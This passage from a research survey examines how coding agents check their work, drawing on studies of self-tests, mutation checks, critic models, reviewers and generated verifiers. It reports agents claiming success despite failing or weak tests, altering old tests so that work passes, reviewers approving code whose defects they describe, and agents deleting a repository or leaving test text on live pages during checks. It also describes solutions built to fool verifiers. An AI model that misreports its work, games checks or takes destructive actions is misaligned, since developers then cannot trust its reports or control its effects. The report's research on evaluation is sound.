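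Devstral Small 2, another small model, added a flush function that passes the call on when the underlying output supports it. A three-way replay doesn't distinguish this correct patch from Qwen's faulty one. In both cases, the test fails on the buggy code and passes on the patch and the developers' fix. The replay shows that a test responds to the bug, but not that it responds to the right part of the repair. A stricter test would clear the record just before the explicit flush and look for a new one just after.

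The test came from Django's developers, so the gap isn't limited to tests that agents write. Gao found this case among 118 repair attempts by the two models on 31 tasks but doesn't estimate how common such cases are.

### How often do wrong submissions follow passing tests?

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how well passing tests predict correct work. They gave agents chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the code left by the previous ones. Hidden tests graded every submission, but the agents never learned the results. They sampled 300 failing and 300 passing submissions from five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, then searched the records for what the agent had done before submitting.

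| What the agent did | Failed submissions | Accepted submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ran tests | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Ran the project's existing tests | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Passed its last test run | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Claimed success | 79.3% | 69.7% |
| Passed its last test run and claimed success | 61.3% | 49.7% |

In 184 of the 300 failed submissions (61%), the agent's last test run had passed and the agent claimed success. The same was true of about half of the accepted submissions, so a passing run and a claim of success together give no reason to trust the work more. Part of the difference between the two groups comes from how models write their closing messages. Claude Fable 5, for example, claimed success in 65% of its failed submissions and 27% of its accepted ones.

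In half of the 184 cases, the last tests the agent ran were the project's existing ones, which often don't cover the new request.

Cuadron and Gupta also had ten models attempt every chain once and examined all 55,487 submissions. The agents ran tests before 97% of them. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. Since 59% of the failures followed a passing run, these rates imply that about 9% of submissions without a passing run failed. The failure rate was therefore less than one percentage point lower after a passing run.

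Testing may have helped more than this result suggests, because agents also use their tests to find and repair mistakes before the hidden tests run. Agents may also test more thoroughly when a request is difficult, which would make tests look less useful than they are. When a second model reran the doubtful cases, it attributed 795 of 4,787 failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it, rather than to the agents.

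*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop a feature over several stages, also found that passing self-tests are weak predictors of correct work. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. In the fairest comparison, between runs at the same stage of the same task, 52.9% of the work passed the hidden tests when the agent's final self-test had passed, and 47.9% did when it had failed. When the previous stage had failed, only 24.5% of the work with a passing self-test was correct.

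### Why do the agents' tests miss the fault?

Agents tend to test the behaviour they have just added, and can miss faults in existing code that they changed to add it. In one of Cuadron and Gupta's examples, GPT-5.6 had added three *decorators*, labels that a programmer puts above a Python function to turn it into a command. The next request was for decorators that work together on the same function. GPT-5.6 rewrote them, tested them in combination, and reported that all 41 tests of that part of the program passed. But two of the decorators no longer created a command when used alone, even though the earlier request had required them to.

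Each request began in a new conversation, so GPT-5.6 had no memory of the earlier one. It looked through the project's history for behaviour it should preserve, found that the decorators were new, and concluded that nobody relied on them yet. The project's visible tests didn't cover using the decorators on their own. Faults like this, where the new feature passed all of its hidden tests and only earlier behaviour broke, made up 38.5% of the cases where a chain first went wrong.

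In other cases, an agent's tests cover the right feature but leave out the difficult inputs. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) analysed 249 failed submissions of finite element code, which divides an object into a mesh of small pieces to simulate how it bends or stretches. One agent's tests passed, but its program failed when the evaluator used a distorted mesh. Another program passed the agent's own tests but failed all six of the benchmark's checks. The analysis covers only failed submissions, so it can't show how often similar tests accompany correct code.

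An agent may also be unable to run the software it is changing. The agents in *GameSWE* (2026) had to change computer games without access to the running game. Instead, they checked syntax, searched text and used mock versions of the game built on their own assumptions. Of the 617 attempts that failed, 427 failed only when the code was loaded into the real game or tested there. In at least 191 of the 617 failed attempts, the agent said in its final message that its checks had passed or that it had verified the work.

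Agents sometimes submit their work even after their own tests expose the fault. In at least 43 of the 300 failed submissions that Cuadron and Gupta studied, the agent's output had listed a failing test that later failed in the hidden grading too. Agents in *FeatureArc* also usually dismissed a failing self-test.

Changing code to make a failing test pass can be just as wrong. In another of Cuadron and Gupta's cases, two old tests failed in a part of the program that Claude Fable 5's request didn't mention. The tests still required a colon that had been removed to meet an earlier request. Fable 5 put the colon back and reported that all 87 tests passed, but this undid work that had passed the hidden tests. It had confirmed that the two tests were failing before it started, but hadn't checked whether they were still correct.

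### Breaking the code to test the tests

Xu and Wu's replay needs a known bug, but developers often want tests for code that works, to catch faults that someone may introduce later. A *mutation check* deliberately adds a fault to the working code and reruns the tests. If they still pass, they can't detect that fault.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses this check in 90 tasks that ask an agent to write tests for an existing project. The agent lists the tests it has added, and the evaluator runs them on the working code, where they must pass. The evaluator then replaces the relevant code with a stub, a placeholder that does nothing useful, and reruns the tests, which must now fail or stop with an error. A judge also uses a rubric to decide whether the tests cover everything the task asked for.

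One task concerns paperless-ngx, a document management program that can also process incoming email. The function under test applies a mail rule, such as marking messages as read, and the stub only returns 0. GPT-5.4 tested a mailbox in which every message had already been read. It asserted that the function returned 0 and changed no messages, and that two messages remained. All three assertions hold for the working code, but also for a function that does nothing, so the tests passed on the stub.

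The expert's solution tested the function in cases where it has to change something. For example, it checked that two unread messages become read and that deleting messages reduces the mailbox from three messages to one, and the stub fails both checks.

Raghavendra and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly in the strongest models' mutation failures. The agents wrote extensive tests with weak assertions, mostly for cases where everything goes well. They rarely tested what a function should not do or what it should leave unchanged. Better models wrote fewer tests, and those tests caught more. Even the best combination of model and software, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, met all the requirements in only 44% of tasks. Every model passed the mutation check more often than it passed the rubric.

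Replacing a whole function with a stub is a crude way to check tests. If a stub replaced the refund script from the earlier example, any test that expects a non-zero total would fail, but the same test might still pass on a script that filters for the wrong quarter. Smaller changes, such as altering one date in the filter, would show whether the tests can catch that mistake.

A failure on the broken code also doesn't prove that an assertion caught the fault. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) points out that a change can crash the program before the test reaches its assertion, and a standard mutation tool still counts the fault as detected. The SWE Atlas check also accepts errors, so a test with no useful assertion could pass it if the stub causes a crash. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* proposes a stricter measure that changes only the value an assertion is supposed to check. A test that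 still passes with the wrong value gets no credit, however much of the program it runs.

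## Does a second check or a separate reviewer catch more?

Coding agents rarely check one change before making the next. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* measured this on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Depending on the model, agents followed 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns in which they edited a file with a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run. Including checks in the same turn as the edit raises the range to 7.3–16.5%. The other edits may still have been tested, since one late test can cover ten edits. But errors that get through tend to stay, and in *FeatureArc*, agents never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one.

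A developer can tell the agent to check more, or have another model do the checking. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* compares 17 designs, which intervene at four points in a run:

- *Initial instructions* (two designs) tell the agent at the start to run what it makes, read the real output and fix what is wrong.
- *Reminders* (three designs) repeat this up to four times during the work, either after edits or every third turn.
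- *Completion checks* (eight designs) reopen the work when the agent tries to finish. Some ask it to inspect or run its changes. Others only state that an automated check found the task incomplete, and the agent receives this message even if its work is correct.
- *Independent review* (four designs) hands the finished work to a separate model, the *critic*, which starts in a fresh context. It tests the work and returns any objections, and the agent then revises once.

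Seven coding models attempted about 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, repeating each task three times under each design. Without extra checks, they solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. They also built 18 visual products, such as a playable game or an animated poster. Raters compared each checked version with the same model's baseline version without knowing which was which. *Net preference* is the share of comparisons the checked version won minus the share it lost.

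| Intervention | Terminal-Bench gain (points) | SWE-bench gain (points) | Terminal-Bench cost | SWE-bench cost | Visual net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08× | 0.93–0.94× | −3.2 |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× | −3.2 |
| Completion checks | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76× for rejections | 1.48–1.56× for rejections | +2.7 |
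| Independent review | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× | +13.2 to +23.8 |

Independent review has the best averages, but on SWE-bench its advantage over the best completion check is mostly that it costs less. That check told agents their work was incomplete, at the latest after 80% of their time had passed, and gained 6.2 points, nearly as much as the best review design. It is expensive because the main agent has to look for a fault that may not exist. On Terminal-Bench, the main agent typically took 12 to 19 more steps after a rejection.

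The price advantage also depends on the models used. Output from the critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, costs less than a quarter as much as output from Qwen3.7-Max, one of the coding models, but four times as much as output from DeepSeek V4-Flash. Review would therefore probably raise costs by a larger percentage for a team whose agent already runs on a very cheap model.

Checking more often doesn't necessarily help much. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a verifier chose each of the agent's steps from three or five candidates. This raised the share of solved tasks from 75.5% to about 76% and more than doubled the cost.

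### Checks that repair work and checks that break it

One Terminal-Bench task asks for a CSV file of a network's edges, each pointing in a specified direction. In the baseline run, MiniMax-M2.5 inspected its files and counted the rows, but the edges were reversed, an error that a structural check like a row count can't detect. In another run, where its initial instructions told it to verify its work, it reread the rule about direction, corrected the file and passed.

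In another task, the agent sets up a Git server that publishes a web page whenever someone pushes code to it. Qwen3.7-Max tested the published pages with and without the extra instruction. With the instruction, it also deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which removed the script that publishes the pages. It tried to rebuild the setup but failed the final test, which it had passed without the instruction. When Kimi K2.7 Code was given a completion check on the same task, it pushed test text to the live pages, left it there, and failed.

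Even a check that does no harm may test the wrong thing. After a reminder, Kimi confirmed that a document compiled cleanly but missed its own word substitutions, which the task prohibited.

### How much do the results vary by model?

The table shows the lowest and highest change in accuracy on Terminal-Bench for each model, in percentage points.

| Coding model | Initial instructions | Reminders | Completion checks | Independent review |
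|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +3.6 to +7.1 | +7.1 to +14.3 | +3.6 to +15.5 | +10.7 to +19.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | +4.0 to +8.0 | +12.0 to +13.3 | +4.0 to +13.3 | +6.7 to +13.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | +6.0 | +1.2 to +4.8 | −3.6 to +3.6 | 0.0 to +9.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.0 to +1.2 | 0.0 to +6.0 | +3.6 to +17.9 | 0.0 to +14.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | −1.2 to +4.8 | −1.2 to +4.8 | −10.7 to +6.0 | 0.0 to +7.1 |
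| Kimi K2.7 Code | −8.3 to −2.4 | −2.4 to +1.2 | −7.1 to +1.2 | −1.2 to +8.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.0 to +3.6 | −3.6 to +4.8 | −2.4 to +7.1 | +5.4 to +11.9 |

Review lowered accuracy least often. Across both coding benchmarks, it did so in 5 of 56 combinations of model and design, compared with 27 of 112 for completion checks. But a single run changes accuracy by slightly more than a percentage point, so many of the smaller gains and losses could be chance.

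Some averages also depend heavily on a single model. On SWE-bench, Kimi gained 13.8 to 20.7 points from review. Without Kimi, the average gains from review fall to 1.9 to 4.8 points, below the 6.7 points for early rejection. On the visual tasks, raters preferred Qwen3.8-Max's reviewed work by a net 71 to 92 points. Without that model, the averages for the four review designs fall from 13 to 24 points down to 4 to 13 points.

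Some of the gains may come from baseline runs that scored low by chance. Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max improved under all 17 designs on Terminal-Bench, and MiniMax did so on SWE-bench. The designs share most of their baseline runs, so low scores in those runs would make every design look helpful. The researchers also used earlier baseline results to pick tasks with room for improvement, so the gains on the full benchmarks could be smaller.

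The scores also depend on the benchmarks' own tests. If a faulty patch passes those tests, as one did in Gao's Django example, a critic that finds the fault gets no credit for it.

### What the critic is told to do

The critic receives the task and can run commands in the agent's environment, but must not change the work. It is prompted to list the requirements, weight them by importance, and identify where work that looks correct could still be wrong. For each requirement, it has to run the product as its user would, through the actual command, web page or interface. Reading the code doesn't count as confirmation, and neither does a passing test suite, because a wrong answer might also pass. The critic may approve the work only if something it ran shows that the requirements are met.

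In one task, MiniMax had to write a pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an IP address. It tested its pattern and declared it finished. The critic tried the line "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1" and got no match, because the pattern required the address to come before the date. MiniMax fixed the pattern and passed. The failing line showed MiniMax what to fix, which a rejection alone would not have done. In another run, the critic correctly diagnosed a fault, but the agent ran out of time before fixing it.

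The four review designs differ in what the critic sees and what it bases its review on. The critic sees either the agent's changes alone or the changes and the whole trajectory. A *task-first* critic works from the requirements. A *claim-guided* critic also looks for the agent's assumptions and claims of success and tries to disprove each one.

| Critic's approach | Critic sees | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain |
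|---|---|---|---|
| Task-first | Changes | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Task-first | Changes and trajectory | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Claim-guided | Changes | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Claim-guided | Changes and trajectory | +8.4 | +6.1 |

Neither approach is clearly better. The smallest Terminal-Bench gain, 5.9 points, was measured from a higher baseline than the others, and accuracy after that review (62.7%) was slightly higher than with the task-first critic that saw the same material (62.0%).

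Showing the critic the trajectory seemed to help on Terminal-Bench but not consistently on SWE-bench, and it made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive. On visual tasks, the critic did better with the changes alone (+21.2 points) than with the trajectory as well (+13.2). When the critic also had to look at the rendered product, the two scores were closer, at +23.8 and +21.6. The researchers recommend giving the critic only the task and the changes by default, which seems reasonable given the cost.

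More review helped somewhat, though not with every model. With the claim-guided critic that saw only the changes, accuracy on Terminal-Bench rose from 62.7% after one review to 66.1% after four successive rounds. Giving the agent four critics' findings together yielded 65.8% and cost 19% less in total than the four rounds. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's accuracy from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

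### Can reviewers tell wrong code from correct code?

Cuadron and Gupta had models review their own and each other's code, and the reviewers did poorly. They took 109 wrong submissions from each of ten models and paired each with a correct submission by the same model for the same request. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 submissions, and could write and run tests before accepting or rejecting each one. The last column shows how often a reviewer rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one.

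| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |

GPT-6 Astra rejected more of the wrong code than Opus 5.5 did, but it rejected correct code about as often. The cases were hard because agents had usually run their own tests before submitting.

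A poor judge of correctness can still help an agent improve, as long as unnecessary revisions do little harm. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected correct submissions, about 98% still passed after the agent revised them. In a separate test, they truthfully told agents that their work had failed, without giving a reason, and allowed one repair after each failure. The share of 20-request chains that agents completed rose by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, but agents also broke earlier behaviour in more of the chains. One round of feedback naming the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of the bare failure message. Independent review may therefore help partly by making the agent recheck its work and partly by telling it where to look.

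Reviewers do better when they can list possible problems instead of giving one verdict. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave review agents 1,000 real code changes, each containing a bug that people later confirmed, without telling the agents there was a bug. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug within its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. This figure measures only recall, so the other comments may have been useful or false alarms. On two large private codebases, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the project, detection rates fell by up to 25.5 percentage points.

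Agents built on the six large frontier models in the study opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Across all ten models, agents ran code in only 8% of their turns. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both said it worked as intended.

A reviewer can also find the defect and approve the code anyway. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed plausible but wrong patches to Django. They accepted fewer patches at high reasoning effort than at low, but many of the reviews that accepted a patch described its defect. Mohammadi's step judge also noticed some invented promises and approved them anyway. A developer who reads only the verdict would miss these findings.

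### Does the reviewer need to be a different model?

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* used Qwen3.7-Plus as the critic for every coding model, so it can't show whether a different critic would do better. Some evidence suggests that models judge their own work more leniently. The three GPT models in Cuadron and Gupta's test accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong submissions but only 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected less of their own correct code, so they were more lenient towards their own work whether or not it was correct. Most of the other reviewers showed little or no such difference.

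Having a model review work in a new session may be more effective than having it review the work twice in the original session, but not clearly more effective than a single review there. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. The model reached an F1 of 28.6% in a new session, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session and 27.1% for a single review there. The difference between the new session and the single review was not significant.

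Song (2026) then added reviewers from other companies in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. One review by the original model in a new session and one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight outside model was no better than the original.

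In Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, the reviewer's ability also seems to matter more than whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then reviewed their own and each other's. The reviewer couldn't run the code, and it wrote the final version itself.

| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before | Solved after | Fixed | Broken |
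|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

When reviewing drafts, GPT-5.5 improved its own but made Claude's worse, replacing 13 working programs with broken ones. A critic that only reports problems, as in the 17-design study, can't break a working program directly, and the agent can test an objection before acting on it. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts produced the largest gain, but Claude working alone solved slightly more problems than the pair did, at $0.23 per problem compared with $0.44.

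## What do coding agents measure when they write the evaluation themselves?

The judges and reviewers in the previous sections had something to measure the work against, such as a rubric, a company's procedure or the original request. Developers can also ask a coding agent to write the evaluation, in which case the agent chooses the criteria as well as writing the code that tests them. For the refund agent, a judge with a rubric might receive the criterion "South's total is $52,300" and only have to look up the figure. A coding agent told to "evaluate this agent" has to identify the quarter as something to check, find a record of the months the query covered, and write code to check them.

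A mistake at any of these steps affects every run the program later grades. A weak test that an agent writes for its own patch usually does less damage, because that patch may be the only one it wrongly passes.

### Counting words in place of judging the work

Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, had models write evaluations for 20 agents, including a trip planner, a hotel search assistant and a program that extracts diagnoses from medical documents. They compared five approaches, each with Claude Haiku 4.5 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

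- *Single prompt:* the model receives the agent's source code and recorded trajectories and writes the evaluation in one reply, without tools.
- *Source only:* Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads the source code but no trajectories.
- *Direct:* Claude Code reads both and writes the evaluation.
- *Plan first:* Claude Code reads both, writes a plan and then implements it.
- *EvalAgent:* the researchers' own system, which adds written guidance to the plan-first approach. The guidance includes instructions for each stage, templates, sample code for reading trajectories, and a service that fetches current documentation for software libraries.

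Without the guidance, the evaluations tended to have many loosely related metrics. They often emphasized response times and token counts, which are easy to extract from a trajectory, over whether the agent had done its task. The code also fell short of the plans. One 1,031-line plan, for a career adviser, called for experts to rate the answers from 1 to 5. The code needed some substitute for the experts, but it only checked whether certain words appeared.

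The evaluation of the trip planner had the same weakness. It searched each itinerary for 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for visiting the museum. Keyword scoring can also penalise good work. One program for the hotel assistant gave credit for matching a location only if the user had asked for San Francisco's financial district, so a correct match for any other place scored zero.

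The table describes the evaluations that Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the 20 agents. The last four rows show how many evaluations use each method of scoring the work.

| | Single prompt | Source only | Direct | Plan first | EvalAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of metrics | 4.9 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Average lines of code | 694 | 1,068 | 844 | 1,902 | 289 |
| Keywords only | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
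| Keywords and a judge | 10 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Judge only | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| Neither | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Zhou and colleagues say the unguided evaluations had more than twelve metrics each, but only the plan-first approach averaged that many. Keyword scoring appeared in 35% to 75% of the evaluations from the four unguided approaches, compared with 20% of EvalAgent's. This comparison may make the unguided evaluations look worse than they are, because 31 of the 46 that counted keywords also used a judge. Only 10% to 25% of each approach's evaluations relied on keywords alone. The counts also don't show how much keywords contributed to the final score, and some keyword checks are reasonable, such as looking for a booking reference that the reply must contain.

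Claude Code used a judge to assess content in 14 evaluations in the source-only approach but only 9 in the direct one, where it had the trajectories. With trajectories, it more often wrote programs that measured durations and counted tool calls. Trajectories do make better checks possible, though. For the medical agent, one program extracted the diagnosis codes the agent had assigned so it could compare them with the correct ones. A source-only program counted words such as "diagnosis" and could not distinguish a correct diagnosis from a sentence saying that the diagnosis was wrong.

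EvalAgent replaced the trip planner's verb count with an LLM judge. The judge is instructed to check whether the plan includes research on the destination, local recommendations, restaurants and a day-by-day itinerary. These criteria mostly concern whether sections are present and thorough, and the judge receives only the request and the final reply. A fluent itinerary that sends the traveller to a museum on its closing day could therefore get full marks.

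### Does the evaluation run?

Zhou and colleagues also measure *Eval@1*, the share of evaluations that run without errors and give a meaningful result on the first attempt. An evaluation fails if it crashes, gives every run a score of zero, or grades invented data instead of the agent's real work. Each approach produced 40 evaluations per model, because the researchers made both a generic and a specific request for each agent.

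| Approach | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Generic requests | Specific requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 15.0% | 17.5% | 7.5% | 25.0% |
| Source only | 45.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Direct | 17.5% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Plan first | 32.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| EvalAgent | 62.5% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 62.5% |

With Sonnet, the source-only approach succeeded in 24 of 40 cases and EvalAgent in 26. The source-only task is easier because the programs never have to read a trajectory, the step where many of the others broke. Some source-only programs also ran on stand-ins for the agent, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge inflated the score. By their own definition, an evaluation of invented data should count as a failure, so the true source-only figure is probably lower. The plan-first programs often handled errors so broadly that they didn't crash, but they misread the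 format of the trajectories and gave zero on every metric.

Much of the guidance's effect on Eval@1 came from helping the model use software libraries correctly. Without the documentation service, EvalAgent's score with Sonnet fell from 65% to 20%. With the service, nine of its 14 failures came from a missing function that one library requires. These are real problems for a developer, but fixing them doesn't improve the evaluation criteria. An evaluation that counts verbs in an itinerary can pass Eval@1 if the counts vary.

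The guidance also mattered more for larger evaluations. When the researchers asked for exactly one metric, the direct, plan-first and EvalAgent approaches all succeeded for 50% to 60% of the agents. With five metrics, the direct approach fell to 30% and the plan-first approach to 40%, while EvalAgent reached 65%. Each percentage is based on only 20 agents, so one agent changes it by five percentage points.

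### Generic and specific requests

A generic request asked for an evaluation of the agent without giving criteria. A specific request named what to measure, such as the "correctness of extracted medical entities and diagnoses" or whether hotel results matched the user's location, dates and amenities.

Specific requests narrowed the gap between EvalAgent and the unguided approaches. Claude Opus 4.5 compared pairs of evaluations, with a tie counted as half a win. EvalAgent's score fell from 97.4% for generic requests to 79.5% for specific ones against the plan-first approach, and from 95.0% to 81.6% against the direct approach. One sentence about what matters seems to provide some of the benefit of the written guidance. It helped less with making the code run, raising Eval@1 by only 2.5 points for the plan-first approach and 12.5 for the direct one. The keyword counts cover only generic requests,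 so it's unclear whether naming the criterion also discourages keyword scoring.

Three human experts, who did not know which system had written which evaluation, also preferred EvalAgent's work to the plan-first version in 79.5% of their judgments. But they used the same comparison criteria as the model, which favour shorter code and fewer files when the function is the same, and plans that are at least 50 lines shorter when both are complete. This gives EvalAgent an advantage, because it is instructed to write 200 to 400 lines of code in two to four files. On how well each evaluation met the user's requirements, Opus rated 41 of 80 comparisons with the plan-first approach as ties, and EvalAgent won 29.

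Short, focused evaluations are easier to maintain, but neither the experts nor Opus tested whether the evaluations could distinguish a working agent from a faulty one.

### Programs that return pass or fail

Yin and colleagues tested generated evaluations on solutions known to be right or wrong. In each of 222 tasks, a model received the same instruction and environment as an agent solving the task, but had to write an executable verifier instead. The researchers then ran each verifier on hidden solutions for its task, 4,993 in total. The 1,566 valid solutions include a reference solution for each task and variants that reach the goal differently. The 3,427 invalid ones include ordinary mistakes, such as a missing argument, and 798 attempts to fool the verifier, for example by faking a sign of success.

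The table shows six of the 19 models, all running in the same agent software, called Pi.

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 13.2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% |

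All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Even Kimi K3, which was the best at accepting valid solutions, failed to accept about 30% of them. Some of the models' failures to accept valid solutions were crashes or timeouts, but more than half of each model's failures were explicit rejections.

The size of the problem depends heavily on what the verifier has to check. These are averages over the 19 models:

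| Verifier checks | Tasks | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's tool calls | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Interactions or the resulting environment state | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| A code change | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

Tool-call tasks define the functions and their arguments, so the models have less to guess. Eight of the models wrote verifiers that were better at accepting valid tool calls than at rejecting invalid ones, and wrong acceptances were more common there. The verifiers that Opus 4.8 wrote accepted 31% of the attacks on these tasks.

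One tool-call task shows both kinds of error. An agent had to change the location in a user's profile without changing the name or email. Opus 4.8's verifier checked the new location but did not properly check the other two fields, and it accepted 12 of 18 invalid solutions. GPT-5.6-sol's verifier was written to parse the profile as structured data, but the profile was ordinary text, so the parsing failed and the verifier rejected all six valid solutions along with the invalid ones.

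### Verifiers that reject everything

Wrong rejections typically come from verifiers like the second one. In records for nine of the models, verifiers that rejected every solution to their task produced 88% to 96% of the explicit wrong rejections. Like the judge that marks every requirement unmet, such a verifier gets a perfect score on invalid solutions without distinguishing them from valid ones.

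Verifiers that reject everything also distort the averages. In a separate set of runs, Yin and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write verifiers for all 222 tasks under four conditions. In one condition, the verifiers accepted 64.0% of valid solutions and rejected 95.0% of invalid ones on average, and 75 of them rejected everything. The other 147 must therefore have accepted about 97% of valid solutions and rejected about 92% of invalid ones. The same calculation for the other three conditions gives acceptance rates of 97% to 98% for valid solutions and rejection rates of 89% to 90% for invalid ones. Excluding the verifiers that reject everything, this model's verifiers are slightly more likely to accept an invalid solution than to reject a valid one.

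A developer with one correct solution to a task could therefore find most of the worst verifiers by running them on that solution. This test would miss some overly strict verifiers, because another 16 to 23 per condition accepted some valid solutions and rejected others.

The models did test their verifiers, but the tests often missed the fault. In one task, a bank's agent had to submit a customer's card application and record why the customer wanted to close an account. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier whose list of permitted tools omitted a harmless query about past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the verifier rejected them all. Astra's own test solution did not include the query, so the test could not have exposed the mistake. That test failed because Astra had already used its 20 permitted runs in the environment. Astra then submitted the verifier, acknowledging that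 it had never seen a correct solution pass.

In another case, a self-test passed even though the verifier was faulty. The verifier, written for a Django bug, rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, although the task allowed such changes and the reference solution made one. Astra's sample solution passed because it changed a different file. More tests with solutions that avoided `__init__.py` would not have exposed the restriction, and neither would tests with wrong patches, since the verifier was right to reject those. Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty verifiers in this way. For eight, the self-tests used only solutions that the faulty check allowed, and for the other eight, no correct solution ever passed. They chose these cases to explain failures, so the even split is not an estimate of how common each cause is.

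Setting Astra to high reasoning effort did not help overall, changing its combined score by less than 1.5 points in either direction. It used more of its allowance to explore, and in Pi it used all 20 runs on 77 of 127 tasks, compared with 4 at low effort. The choice of agent software mattered more. Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 in Pi and 66.2 in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6-sol scored 52.9 in Pi and 26.2 in Codex. Reasoning settings also differed between these programs, so the software may not explain the whole gap.

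### What guidance does for verifiers

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tried to improve verifiers by changing the instructions and materials that the model receives. Their system adds three things to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent:

- A list of the evidence that the verifier will have when it grades the work, with a rule that the environment state overrides anything the agent said.
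- A searchable library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, banking and airlines, for requirements that a task leaves unstated.
- Nine principles for writing verifiers. One is to use the weakest comparison that still separates right from wrong, such as checking the type of an error and not its exact wording.

The researchers compared the generated verifiers' verdicts with those of each benchmark's official verifier, excluding tasks and solutions where they had found the official verifier faulty. The table gives the agreement as Cohen's kappa, counting missing verdicts as wrong. GLM-5.2 wrote all the generated verifiers.

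| Benchmark | OpenCode alone | Best of seven ordinary coding agents | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Veritas did best on all four, but some of the leads are small. On τ²-bench, two runs of the same setup differed by 0.04 in one case and 0.08 in another, so Veritas's lead there over the best ordinary agent could be chance. Zhang and colleagues also designed Veritas using the tasks in the first two rows, so the last two are a fairer test. With GPT-5.6-sol, however, OpenAI's Codex produced better verifiers than Veritas on the three benchmarks where the two could be compared.

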